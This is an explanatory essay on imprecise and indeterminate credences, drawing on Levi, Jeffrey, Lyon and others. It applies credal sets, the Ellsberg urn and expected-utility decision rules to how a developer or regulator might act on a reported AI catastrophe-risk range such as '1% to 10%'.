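# Imprecise and indeterminate credences in reports of AI risk

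## Credences, sets of probabilities and risk estimates

A safety report on an advanced AI system might contain the sentence "we put the risk between 1% and 10%". A reader can't tell from this whether the writers have a single probability that they can pin down only roughly, or think the evidence supports no single probability at all. In the terms of Isaac Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, the first is an imprecise credence and the second an indeterminate one, though many authors use "imprecise probability" for both. Someone deciding whether to release the system may not know how to use a range, and the two kinds of credence can call for different choices.

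### Credence and frequency

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, given as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The standard way to make the number concrete is through betting, an approach that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* traces to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. If a bet pays $1 when the claim is true and nothing otherwise, a person's credence is the price in dollars at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell the bet. Someone with a credence of 0.03 that a certain system will cause a disaster would buy or sell the bet at 3 cents.

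A rational person's credences also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.3 in each of two claims that can't both be true, but only 0.5 in the claim that one or the other is true. A bettor can sell them a $1 bet on each claim for a total of 60 cents, then buy a $1 bet on the combined claim from them for 50 cents. Whatever happens, the payouts cancel and the person loses 10 cents. Credences that obey the rules of probability prevent a sure loss of this kind, which is one common argument that credences should obey those rules. A probability function assigns numbers to claims in a way that obeys them.

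A frequency, unlike a credence, is the proportion of actual cases in some class that turn out a certain way. It depends on the choice of class but not on what anyone believes. An actuary will get different figures for a man's chance of living to 80 depending on whether she counts him among men, non-smokers or philosophy professors. One-off events are a bigger problem, because even a fair coin lands heads either 0% or 100% of the time if it is tossed only once. Where good frequencies exist, they should guide credences. For example, a person who knows only that 3% of flights on a route arrive late should have a credence of about 0.03 that tonight's flight will. But people can also have credences about events for which there are no good frequencies.

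Actuaries can check a flood model against flood records, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that nobody can do this for catastrophic AI risks, because the catastrophes haven't happened and the near-misses are poorly documented. So a figure like "between 1% and 10%" for such an event can't simply be an observed rate, and must depend at least partly on people's credences.

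### Expected utility

Credences guide choices through expected utility. The decision-maker gives every possible outcome a utility, a number for how good or bad it is, and then weights each outcome by its probability. For an option *A* with outcomes *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, which come about in the circumstances *E*₁ to *E*ₙ, the formula is:

EU(*A*) = *p*(*E*₁)·*u*(*x*₁) + … + *p*(*E*ₙ)·*u*(*x*ₙ)

Here *p* is the decision-maker's probability function and *u* is their utility function. According to expected utility theory, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes this as the prevailing theory of rational choice.

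Suppose a developer can release a system or hold it back. Holding it back has utility 0. Releasing it has utility 10 if all goes well and −190 if there is a disaster. (The units are arbitrary.) At the two ends of the range in the imaginary report, the expected utility of release is:

- with a 1% risk: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−190) = 8
- with a 10% risk: 0.90 × 10 + 0.10 × (−190) = −10

The developer should release if the risk is below the break-even point of 5% and hold back if it is above. But the formula requires a single value of *p*, and the report gives an interval with 5% in the middle.

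### Sets of probability functions

Philosophers and statisticians use a credal set to represent a state of belief that a single probability function doesn't capture. A credal set is a set of probability functions, each of which gives one exact number to every claim in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have complete and exact opinions but disagree with each other. The committee as a whole represents the person's state of belief.

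The lower probability of a claim is the smallest value that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. If these are 1% and 10% for a disaster, they are 90% and 99% for no disaster, because each member's probabilities for disaster and no disaster add up to 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* also gives a betting version, which replaces the single fair price with a highest buying price, the lower probability, and a lowest selling price, the upper probability. Someone whose prices for the $1 bet on disaster are 1 cent and 10 cents will neither buy nor sell it at 5 cents.

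It is tempting to treat the interval between the two values as the whole story. It isn't, and an urn with 90 balls shows why. Thirty balls are red, the other sixty are black or yellow, and nobody has said in what proportion. One ball will come out at random. The probability of red is 1/3. The probability of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and so could the probability of yellow. A credal set for this urn contains a function for every possible split, of which these are three:

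| Member of the set | Red | Black | Yellow | Black or yellow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All sixty are black | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Thirty of each | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| All sixty are yellow | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The probabilities of black and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3, but in every row they sum to 2/3. Suppose one bet pays $1 on black and another pays $1 on yellow. The pair pays $1 whenever the ball isn't red, so its expected value is exactly two thirds of a dollar under every member of the set. If each bet is instead judged by its own interval, its minimum expected value is zero, and adding the two minimums wrongly gives zero as the minimum for the pair.

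A careful reader could correct this mistake, since red's 1/3 leaves 2/3 for the other colours, but intervals can also lose information that no reader could recover. A smaller set containing only the first and last rows of the table gives every colour and every combination of colours the same lower and upper probability as the full set, so no list of intervals can distinguish the two sets. They can still have different implications for a choice. If a sure 40 cents is offered alongside the bets on black and on yellow, the black bet is best on the first row and the yellow bet is best on the last. The sure 40 cents is best only for functions near the even split, which the smaller set does not contain. Levi preferred sets to upper and lower probabilities partly because sets preserve distinctions that the bounds lose.

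The same thing happens in risk models, where the effect can be large. Suppose an analyst splits an attack into two steps that both have to succeed, and gives each step a probability between 1% and 10%. If the steps are independent, the whole attack has a probability between 0.01% and 1%. But if a system that can do the first step can always do the second, the probability could be as high as 10%. The intervals for the two steps are the same in both cases, and only the probability functions in the set record how the steps are related. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independence. They think this is rarely justified because capabilities tend to rise together, so a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection.

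When new evidence comes in, each member of the set updates separately. The rule is conditionalisation: after learning *E*, the new probability of a claim *X* is the old probability of *X* and *E* together, divided by the old probability of *E*. Say there is a safety test that a system bound for disaster fails 80% of the time and any other system fails 20% of the time, and that every member of the set accepts those figures. The system fails. For the members at the two ends of the range, the new risk is:

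- starting from 1%: 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.198) ≈ 4%
- starting from 10%: 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) ≈ 31%

The fail raises the range from 1–10% to about 4–31%. By the same calculation, a pass would have lowered it to roughly 0.3–3%. Every probability in the set would then have been below the 5% break-even point in the release decision above, so all of them would have supported releasing the system. After the fail, the range still includes probabilities on both sides of 5%, but most of it is above 5%, which supports holding back.

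### Having a belief, knowing it and reporting it

In practice, someone has to get these numbers from people, and any procedure for doing this is called elicitation. It may consist of plain questions, bets, or an expert panel with a facilitator and a fixed protocol.

What a person believes, what they think they believe and what they tell others can differ. An engineer might plan every working day as if a component had a 5% chance of failing, say 2% when a colleague asks, and write "under 1%" in a document for management. The first number is closest to the engineer's belief, the second reflects imperfect self-knowledge, and the third is written with management in mind. The belief, the engineer's view of it and the report can each involve a range. Levi compared measuring credences to measuring quantities in physics, where nobody expects perfect precision either, and added that people may not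 know the contents of their own credal state. Both points are compatible with that state containing one probability function or many.

There is good evidence that the way questions are asked can easily change the credences people report. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan (2019) gave about 180 people on training courses some facts from the 2011 census of England and Wales, then asked them how probable it was that the number of Muslims exceeded 8 million and how probable it was that it exceeded 2 million. The half who got the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both questions. They weren't a random sample, but the pattern held across ten courses with a single exception. It is harder to say why the first number had this effect. It may have distorted people's reports of credences they already had. It is also possible that some had no settled credence before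 the question and formed one around that number.

The width of a reported range is a rather poor guide to the state of belief behind it. In some studies, as few as 65% of the intervals that people were 95% sure contained the right answer actually did. In a small experiment on how long to allow for a taxi ride to Heathrow airport, O'Hagan first asked some people for a time they were 95% confident of not exceeding, and others for a time they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. Both groups' first answers averaged about 90 minutes. People asked for 95% seem to give a range that strikes them as very likely, and they might well give the same one for 99%. Experts may also narrow their ranges to look expert, or widen them when a wrong answer could have consequences for them.

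Bets don't fully solve the problem. People can bet against their real opinion to exploit someone else's odds, and a bet can change the facts. For example, a large enough bet on sleeping well tonight could keep the bettor awake. When several experts' estimates are combined, it is also unclear whose beliefs the result expresses. An average may match nobody's credence, and a group "consensus" may be a compromise that no member believes.

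### Who reports AI risk and who acts on it

The evaluator is whoever reports a risk estimate for an AI system, and may be its developer, an outside reviewer or an expert panel. Laws now push developers in particular to estimate risk. Jackson and colleagues list the EU AI Act's Code of Practice, which calls for risk modelling and risk estimation by "state of the art" methods without defining them, and New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to disclose safety frameworks. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks, such as contributing to an event that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, and to publish the assessments.

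Because there is so little data on the events themselves, evaluators rely heavily on expert elicitation. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), each expert gives a best guess for a quantity in the model, with a confidence interval around it to represent their own uncertainty. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) treats elicited probabilities as degrees of belief that new information can update.

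The people who act on the results include developers, who may pause a deployment or tighten security, and regulators, who may set risk thresholds or order audits. They don't all need the same kind of estimate. Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a threshold may require conservative assumptions and an upper bound, while a rough or lower-bound figure may be enough for someone who only needs to choose which safeguard to fund first.

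## Two meanings of a range: an unknown number or no single number

Levi first separated imprecise from indeterminate credences in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974, reprinted 2016). He returned to the subject in 1985 because he thought strict Bayesians, who hold that a rational agent is committed to exactly one probability function, had misunderstood their critics. When critics objected that the evidence often can't justify one exact number, strict Bayesians tended to reply that nobody can state their credences with perfect precision. Levi thought this reply addressed imprecision, when the critics' objection was about indeterminacy.

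### The black box and permissible functions

Both sides can use the same credal set but disagree about what its members represent. On what Levi called the black box reading, each function in the set is a hypothesis about the person's actual credences, and only one can be true. The set may be large because little is known about which one that is.

On the permissibility reading, the functions are those the person has not ruled out for calculating expected utilities. They aren't hypotheses, and none of them is the true one. The whole set is the person's state of belief, so someone who knew that state perfectly would still report the whole set.

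Take the developer who puts the risk of disaster between 1% and 10% and should release the system only if the risk is below 5%. If the range is imprecise, the developer has one credence somewhere inside it, say 3%. The expected utility of release is then 0.97 × 10 + 0.03 × (−190) = 4, so release is the better option given the developer's own credence, even if the developer hasn't realised it. Better questions could reveal this. If the range is indeterminate, release is better under some permissible credence functions and worse under others, so there is no such fact to discover. New evidence about the system might change that, but more skilful questioning won't.

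Options that can't be ranked differ from options that are tied. If two options are equal in value, a small improvement to either one makes it better than the other. But raising the utility of a successful release from 10 to 11 would still leave release better than holding back at a 1% risk and worse at 10%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this resistance to small improvements to distinguish options that can't be compared from options that are equally good. But the resistance doesn't show which kind of range someone has, because a developer who is unsure of their own single credence might hesitate in the same way.

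The two readings also differ over which credence functions belong in the set. If we learn that a colleague's credence is either 2% or 8%, we have no reason to add 5% to the list of hypotheses. But Levi thought that if the colleague is torn between 2% and 8%, 5% should be permissible too, because it is a possible way of resolving the conflict. He therefore required a set of permissible functions to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members.

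This requirement is controversial, partly because events that are independent under two functions may not be independent under their average, a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* raises. In the two-step attack, one function might give each step 1% and another 10%, with the steps independent under both. The whole attack then gets 0.01% from the first function and 1% from the second. The even average of the two functions gives each step 5.5% and the whole attack 0.505%, whereas the whole attack would get about 0.3% if the steps were still independent.

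Levi's clearest illustration of how the readings come apart in practice is in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999), a conference paper whose journal version appeared in 2000. One gamble wins $55 if some claim is true and loses $45 if it is false. A second gamble loses $45 if the claim is true and wins $55 if it is false. The person can also decline and get nothing. If *x* is the probability of the claim, the expected values in dollars are:

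- first gamble: 55*x* − 45(1 − *x*) = 100*x* − 45
- second gamble: −45*x* + 55(1 − *x*) = 55 − 100*x*
- declining: 0

The first gamble beats declining when *x* is above 0.45, and the second beats it when *x* is below 0.55. Every value of *x* meets at least one of these conditions, so declining is never the best of the three options. Both sides therefore agree that someone who has all three options should take one of the gambles.

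Now suppose the person is offered the gambles one at a time, without expecting the other, and declines both. Declining the first makes sense only if *x* is at most 0.45, and declining the second only if *x* is at least 0.55. A strict Bayesian has to conclude that at least one refusal was a mistake, even if the person doesn't know their own *x* and can't tell which. But if every value from 0 to 1 is permissible, both refusals are acceptable, because each is best under some permissible value and Levi saw no obligation to use the same value on both occasions.

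### Commitment and performance

A strict Bayesian doesn't have to claim that people have exact probabilities in mind. Levi put the view in two ways. People may have a single probability function without being able to recognise it. Or they may only be committed to having one, and fall short because of poor memory, limited ability to calculate, lack of self-awareness or emotional stress.

Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, gives an example that fits the idea of a commitment well: the probability that 1,000 tosses of a fair coin will give exactly 425 heads. People who know the formula are committed to one exact answer, but if they have five seconds to reply, they will probably say something like "less than 1%". Their range comes from the time limit, and they could use a calculator to replace it with the exact number.

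The standards for a rational credence still apply to someone who can only state it roughly. Seidenfeld (2019) illustrates this with rounding in *Isaac Levi*, a retrospective on Levi's work. If three outcomes are equally likely and one of them must happen, a person who rounds each probability to 0.33333 has probabilities that sum to 0.99999. The slip is understandable, but it still violates the person's own standards, and nobody would conclude from it that probabilities needn't sum to 1.

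Levi didn't think that human limitations counted against strict Bayesianism in particular, because people sometimes fall short of any standard of rationality, including his own. So the observation that nobody can tell a credence of 0.75 from one of 0.75001 does little to support indeterminate credences. A strict Bayesian can accept this and still treat the single exact number as an ideal to approximate.

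Levi disputed the ideal itself, holding that even superhumans ought not always to have a single probability function. A being with perfect memory, unlimited computing power and complete self-knowledge could look at the urn with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones and still not know how many are black. It could decline to settle on one probability for black while fully knowing its own mind. Levi wrote that such a refusal may come from "a very clear and cool judgment" that a definite number would be arbitrary on the available evidence. In *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View* (2002) he compared the demand for a single number to forbidding someone to suspend judgment about a hypothesis when neither logic nor rationality favours either side.

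Levi placed himself in a line of critics that included the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and the statisticians Ronald Fisher and Jerzy Neyman. The others tended to say that it is sometimes rational to make no probability judgment. Levi, following the philosopher Henry Kyburg, preferred to say that the person makes an indeterminate one. Levi's description seems to fit the urn better, because "black or yellow" has a definite probability even if black alone does not.

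A person can also be unsure what their own indeterminate state includes. Imagine a reviewer whose evidence leaves every risk from 2% to 4% permissible, but who is short of time and reports 1–10%. Thinking it through would narrow the report to 2–4%, but no further, because the evidence itself leaves that range open. This would matter a great deal in the release decision, because the reported range extends to both sides of the 5% break-even point, while every credence function the reviewer actually regards as permissible supports release.

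In *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), the statistician Peter Walley drew a related distinction between cases in which there is a correct but unknown probability and cases of real indeterminacy. He also asked whether a credal set captures all of a person's dispositions to bet or only some. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that most models capture only some. For example, someone who has agreed to buy a $1 bet at 1 cent and to sell it at 10 cents might also accept a price in between, such as 2 cents, that nobody has asked them about.

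### Good's metaphor and Jeffrey's reply

The black box metaphor comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In the model usually named after him, a person can't look inside the box but can observe the comparisons that come out of it. For instance, someone may think a flood this year is less likely than rolling a six but more likely than rolling two sixes in a row. Their credence in a flood must then be between 1/36 and 1/6, and more comparisons could narrow that range.

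It isn't clear that Good believed there was an exact number in the box. He sometimes wrote as if precise estimates were merely convenient for calculation. When Levi (2007), in *Probability Logic and Logical Probability*, listed writers who rejected the demand for a single probability function, he included Good with "maybe" in brackets. Whether the number exists makes little difference to decisions. Levi allowed for an "as if" version of the black box reading, on which there may be no fact about which function is right but the person must still choose as though there were. That person faces the same constraints as someone with a real number in the box.

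Levi's main target in 1985 was the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Jeffrey had written the year before that his own form of Bayesianism naturally identified belief states with infinite sets of probability functions, and that Levi seemed to be describing the same thing while calling it un-Bayesian. The origin of Jeffrey's sets helps explain why Levi objected. Jeffrey started with a person's preferences and worked backwards to the probabilities and utilities that would explain them. More than one pair of probability and utility functions can produce the same preferences, and Jeffrey's set contains the probability functions from all these pairs.

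Levi showed with a small example that the functions in such a set can't all be permissible. The best of three possible outcomes has utility 1, the worst has utility 0, and the middle one is in between. The value of "best or worst" is the probability of the best outcome divided by the combined probability of the best and the worst.

| | Probability of best, middle, worst | Utility of middle | Value of "best or worst" |
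| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First pair | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Second pair | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| First probabilities with second utilities | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

In the first two rows the middle outcome is better than "best or worst", so both pairs fit a person with that preference. Levi's rule is that any permissible probability function can go with any permissible utility function. If both functions of each kind are permissible, the combination in the last row should also be permissible, but it reverses the preference. Jeffrey had assumed that the person has only one ranking. Levi therefore thought Jeffrey's set made sense as a list of hypotheses about someone with definite preferences, but not as a state of indeterminate belief. Other decision theorists have challenged the rule on which this argument depends.

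Jeffrey (1987), in *Indefinite Probability Judgment*, replied that he would explain how his view related to Levi's "without addressing the merits". His main concession, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was that the multiplicity in his theory arises even when preferences are completely determinate, and so has nothing to do with Levi's questions about decisions.

Jeffrey still accepted that a rational person may have an indeterminate credence. He thought that real people's preferences are fragmentary, and that rational people don't always need definite preferences or precise probabilities. When some of a person's probability and utility functions favour one option and some favour another, he thought decision theory doesn't determine which to choose. But he expected to need indeterminate credences less often than Levi did, because he was more willing to settle on one function.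 Faced with several possibilities and no reason to favour any of them, he would tend to spread his probability evenly and call the result "a precise characterization of my uncertainty". For the urn, this would mean giving each colour a probability of 1/3.

Usage has since moved away from Levi's. "Imprecise probability" is now commonly used for both notions, due in large part to Walley's book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows this usage and describes what Levi called an imprecise credence as one that someone has imperfectly introspected or elicited. Levi kept the terms he had used since the early 1970s but didn't want to argue over words. Seidenfeld joked that SIPTA, the learned society for imprecise probability, has the wrong "I" in its name and needs two. By Levi's definitions, most of the theory the society works on is about indeterminate probability.

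### Vague credences

Levi thought that an indeterminate credence is a well-defined set of permitted probability functions, with exact boundaries, though he accepted that the ends of a range may be blurry when somebody is trying to measure a credence. Lyon, by contrast, compares credences to clouds rather than marbles. A bad scale measures a marble's definite mass only roughly, but even perfect equipment couldn't find one exact mass for a cloud, because a cloud has no definite edge.

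On this view, credal sets are flawed because their endpoints are as exact as a single number. A person who can't say why their credence in rain should be 80% rather than 81% probably can't say why their range should start at 70% rather than 69% either. Lyon gives the example of an urn with 100 balls, exactly 30 of them black and the rest red or blue in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing blue can then be anything from 0 to 0.7. But if someone says only that *about* 30 balls are black, the upper end of the range is no longer exact. Lyon argues that most real evidence is inexact in this way, because so much of it comes from what other people tell us in ordinary language.

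Credal sets may still be useful. Lyon treats them as imperfect models and discusses an analogy from the philosopher David Christensen. A lake has no exact northernmost point, but giving its northern and southern latitudes is still much more accurate than giving a single latitude for the whole lake. The philosopher Patrick Maher objected that some credences are too blurry for a range to help in this way. Any range for the credence that there is intelligent life in the Andromeda galaxy would have very uncertain ends, and Maher would rather use one number because it is simpler.

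Lyon proposes giving each probability function a degree of membership in the set, from 0 to 1. For his credence in rain, membership is highest at 80% and falls gradually on both sides. A single number can then describe the credence's centre and a range its spread, so it may be worth asking people for both. Lyon insists that the degree of membership is not the probability that a given function is the person's true credence. If it were, there would be one true credence after all, and the model would be another version of the black box.

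### Ellsberg's urn

The urn with red, black and yellow balls comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who presented it in 1961 as a problem for standard decision theory. Levi used it to show that the black box and permissibility readings can lead to opposite verdicts on the same behaviour. A person first chooses between bets I and II, then says how they would choose between III and IV if those were offered instead.

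| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I: red | $100 | $0 | $0 | $33.33 |
| II: black | $0 | $100 | $0 | $0 to $66.67 |
| III: red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | $33.33 to $100 |
| IV: black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | $66.67 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. Both times they go for the bet with known odds. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be the probabilities of red, black and yellow. For someone who maximises expected utility with a single probability function, the two preferences imply:

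- I over II: *r* > *b*
- IV over III: *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and therefore *b* > *r*

These can't both be true. The derivation doesn't use the fact that a third of the balls are red, so no unusual belief about the urn's contents would reconcile the preferences. A dislike of financial risk wouldn't reconcile them either, because every bet pays $100 or nothing, so an expected utility maximiser who prefers more money to less will take the bet they think more likely to win.

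A person who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 could still pick I and IV, because they are indifferent within each pair. We can rule this out by raising the prize on the two bets with unknown odds, II and III, to $110. Bet II is then worth $36.67 to this person and bet I $33.33, so they have to switch to II. For I and IV both to remain the better choices, *b* would have to be below about 0.303 and *y* below about 0.273, but the two have to sum to 0.667.

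With the original prizes, Levi's analysis starts from the full set of functions for the urn. Bet I is at least as good as II under every function that gives black a probability of 1/3 or less. Bet IV is at least as good as III under every function that gives black 1/3 or more. Each of the popular choices is therefore best under some permissible function. Levi calls such a choice "E-admissible", and a rational person may make it without using the same function for both choices.

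This defence isn't available on the black box reading, where the set is a list of guesses about one function. Any function that strictly favours I over II also favours III over IV. A person who doesn't know which function is theirs can estimate it, but should use the same estimate for both choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Katie Steele (2007) with the general point. If the beliefs were merely hard to introspect, the person's choices would be rational only if some function in the set made both of them best. No function does this for someone who strictly prefers I to II and IV to III, so that pattern is rational only if the beliefs are really indeterminate.

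Strict Bayesians also object that these choices violate the sure-thing principle, which says to ignore any outcome that two options share. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, and III and IV both pay $100 on yellow. If we ignore the yellow column, the second choice is identical to the first, so anyone who prefers I should also prefer III. Levi accepted the principle but denied that these choices violate it. In his view, someone who takes bet I has picked one of two options that their beliefs don't rank, without judging it better than II.

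His defence covers two separate choices. If the person instead has to pick one bet from each pair for a single draw, I and IV together pay exactly $100 whatever the colour, and so do II and III, so someone who wants a guaranteed payout has no reason to favour the popular combination over the other.

Indeterminacy makes the popular pattern permissible, but it doesn't explain why anyone would consistently prefer it. When the choices are separate, the same credal set also permits II with III, I with III, and II with IV. If only beliefs guided people's choices, we might expect them to pick more or less arbitrarily, yet many consistently choose known odds. One possible explanation is caution. The expected value of bet I is at least $33.33, while that of II could be zero. The expected value of IV is at least $66.67, while that of III could be as low as $33.33. Levi allowed people to break a deadlock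 on such grounds of security, but he didn't require it.

### How people choose, and why

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the popular pattern as a robust finding for many experimental subjects, but adds that experiments by Binmore and colleagues (2012) and Voorhoeve and colleagues (2016) suggest it is rarer than researchers usually assume.

It is hard to infer from this whether people have indeterminate credences. Someone with an indeterminate credence may choose any of the four combinations, so a low rate of the popular one doesn't show that people have single credences. A high rate would count against the claim that people are strict Bayesians, but indeterminacy isn't the only possible explanation. In work on a similar two-colour problem of Ellsberg's, the psychologists Craig Fox and Amos Tversky attribute choices of this kind to a psychological effect, ambiguity aversion.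 *Ambiguity aversion* (Arló-Costa and Helzner 2010) describes this as an indirect defence of standard decision theory and contrasts it with an explanation based on indeterminate probabilities. If the pattern is only a quirk of psychology, a theory of how people *ought* to choose doesn't need to accommodate it.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) suggest instead that people suspect a trick. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet often has an advantage, and people may carry habits suited to such situations into the laboratory. Suppose a person expects to find only 20 black balls whenever the experimenter offers a bet on black, and only 20 yellow balls whenever the experimenter offers a bet on "red or yellow". They would give bet II a 22% chance, against 33% for bet I, and bet III a 56% chance, against 67% for bet IV. So they would choose I and IV while holding exact probabilities. The contradiction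 disappears because *b* and *y* have different values in the two choices.

An experimenter could test this by sealing the urn and then letting people choose whether black or yellow wins. If the preference for known odds mostly disappeared, suspicion would be a good explanation of it. That result wouldn't refute Levi's argument, which is about what a person may rationally choose when they know the urn isn't rigged but still don't know how many of the balls are black.

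## Decision rules when a range hides one credence

When a range hides a single credence, expected utility theory still applies. The developer has to estimate that credence and then choose the option with the highest expected utility. Estimating it is hard because several reasonable-looking ways of turning a range into one number can lead to opposite decisions.

### A hypothetical release decision

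Suppose the developer in the hypothetical release decision above has a third option. Let *H* be the claim that unrestricted release leads to a disaster, and let *p* be the developer's credence in *H*, which the safety report puts between 1% and 10%. The developer can release the system without restrictions, release it in stages to a limited number of users, or withhold it. Staged release brings less benefit than unrestricted release if *H* is false, and about half the loss if *H* is true.

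| Option | Utility if *H* is false | Utility if *H* is true | Expected utility | At 1% | At 5% | At 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release | 10 | −190 | 10 − 200*p* | 8 | 0 | −10 |
| Staged release | 4 | −96 | 4 − 100*p* | 3 | −1 | −6 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Release beats withholding when *p* is below 5%, and it beats staged release when *p* is below 6%. Staged release beats withholding only when *p* is below 4%. So release is best below 5%, withholding is best above 5%, and staged release is never best.

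Staged release scores worse than another option at both credences, though it looks like a natural compromise for a developer who can't tell whether their credence is 3% or 8%. At 3%, staged release scores 1 and release scores 4, while at 8%, staged release scores −4 and withholding scores 0. If the two credences are equally likely, staged release averages −1.5, which is still worse than withholding. In practice, the first stage might partly serve as a test by revealing whether *H* is true before most users have access, but the payoffs here leave out that benefit.

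### From a range to a number

For a range of 1% to 10%, the most obvious estimate of the hidden credence is the midpoint, 5.5%. Another is the geometric mean, the square root of 1% times 10%, which is about 3.2% and differs from both endpoints by the same factor.

A third method puts a probability distribution over the possible credences and takes its mean. If the distribution is log-uniform from 1% to 10%, the credence *p* is as likely to lie between 1% and 2% as between 4% and 8%, because each interval covers one doubling. The mean is then (0.10 − 0.01) / ln(0.10/0.01), or about 3.9%.

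The answer can even depend on how the range is expressed. The midpoint of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, but the same range can be written as "between one in 100 and one in 10". Halfway between 10 and 100 is 55, and one in 55 is 1.8%. If every number from 10 to 100 is equally likely, the mean probability is about 2.6%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general problem, which the philosopher Jake Chandler raised in 2014, that an even spread over a quantity is an uneven spread over its inverse. Its real-world example is ice in clouds, where scientists can describe much the same thing by how long the ice stays up or how fast it falls.

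| Method | Estimate of *p* | Expected utility of release | Best option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Midpoint of the percentages | 5.5% | −1.0 | Withhold |
| Mean of a log-uniform spread | 3.9% | +2.2 | Release |
| Geometric mean | 3.2% | +3.7 | Release |
| Mean of an even spread over "one in *N*" | 2.6% | +4.9 | Release |
| Midpoint of "one in *N*" | 1.8% | +6.4 | Release |

There is a good argument for using the mean once the spread is settled. Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, considered someone unsure of a "definitive number", a number they would adopt as their probability if they knew it. A hidden credence fits this description. Howard showed that for a single event, consistency requires the mean of the possible values rather than the median, which some people had suggested.

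The release decision shows why. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the developer's credence is 2% and a 40% chance that it is 10%. Release then has a 60% chance of scoring 6 and a 40% chance of scoring −10, for an average of −0.4. The mean credence, 5.2%, gives this same score, while the median, 2%, gives 6. By the same argument, someone who accepts the log-uniform spread should use its mean, 3.9%, rather than its median, 3.2%.

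Nuclear regulators also use means. Most of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's limits on risk apply to mean values, according to guidance written for the agency, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017). In a typical probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the mean lies around the 70th to 80th percentile, well above the median, because a few very high possible values pull it up.

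The mean is sensitive to what lies beyond the reported range. Suppose the possible credences follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 3.2%. If the range from 1% to 10% covers 90% of the curve, the mean is about 4.0% and the developer should release. If it covers only 70%, the mean is about 5.9% and the developer should withhold. People's ranges are often too narrow, so the second case is plausible.

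Howard's argument doesn't help us choose the spread. Each method in the table makes an assumption about what we don't know of the developer's credence, and that assumption may be wrong. A best guess from the developer would be better evidence than any of these formulas.

### Checking whether the number matters

Before anyone works on a better estimate, it is worth checking whether one could change the decision. Sensitivity analysis does this by varying an input over its plausible values and recording how the result changes. For instance, if the system has passed the safety test described above, release is best throughout the new range, so the developer can stop refining the estimate, even though the top of that range is about ten times the bottom.

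*Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a review of methods for getting prior beliefs from people, notes that even a coarse procedure can give information that is useful in practice, and that a large bias in someone's stated beliefs may have a negligible effect on the result. It therefore recommends testing how far the result depends on the features that are hardest to elicit.

With the original range of 1% to 10%, the decision depends only on whether the credence is above or below 5%. A developer who learns that their credence is below 5% should release, whether it is 2% or 4%. To find out which side of 5% it is on, the developer might only need to imagine an urn with 20 balls, one of them black, and ask whether *H* seems more or less likely than drawing the black ball.

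That question should work reasonably well at 5%, but people find it hard to estimate tiny probabilities. If the break-even point were one in a million, a developer might be unable to say with any confidence whether *p* was above or below it. If *p* is very close to the break-even point, the question will be hard to answer, but the answer won't matter much. At 4.9%, wrongly withholding the system loses only 0.2 units.

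The utilities need the same check. If we compare only release and withholding, and keep the benefit of a successful release at 10, a disaster with a utility of −90 raises the break-even point to 10%, so release is at least as good across the whole range. A utility of −990 lowers it to 1%, so withholding is at least as good across the whole range. People who disagree about whether a disaster is about ten or a hundred times as bad as a successful release is good may gain more from discussing that than from narrowing the range for *p*.

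### What more information is worth

We can value further elicitation by comparing the developer's expected utility from deciding now with that from deciding after getting the answer. Under the log-uniform spread, a developer with no more information releases, for an expected utility of 2.2. There is a 70% chance that *p* is below 5%, and in those cases it averages about 2.5%, so releasing has an expected utility of 5.0. In the other cases the developer withholds and gets 0. Learning which side of 5% their credence is on therefore gives the developer an expected utility of 0.70 × 5.0 = 3.5, so the answer is worth 3.5 − 2.2 = 1.3 units.

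If every percentage between 1% and 10% is equally likely instead, the developer starts out withholding, and the same calculation gives a value of 1.8 units. The two spreads support opposite decisions today, but either would justify asking a few more questions, which would probably cost far less than a tenth of the benefit of a successful release. Learning the exact credence would be worth no more than learning which side of 5% it is on, because the developer would make the same choice with either piece of information.

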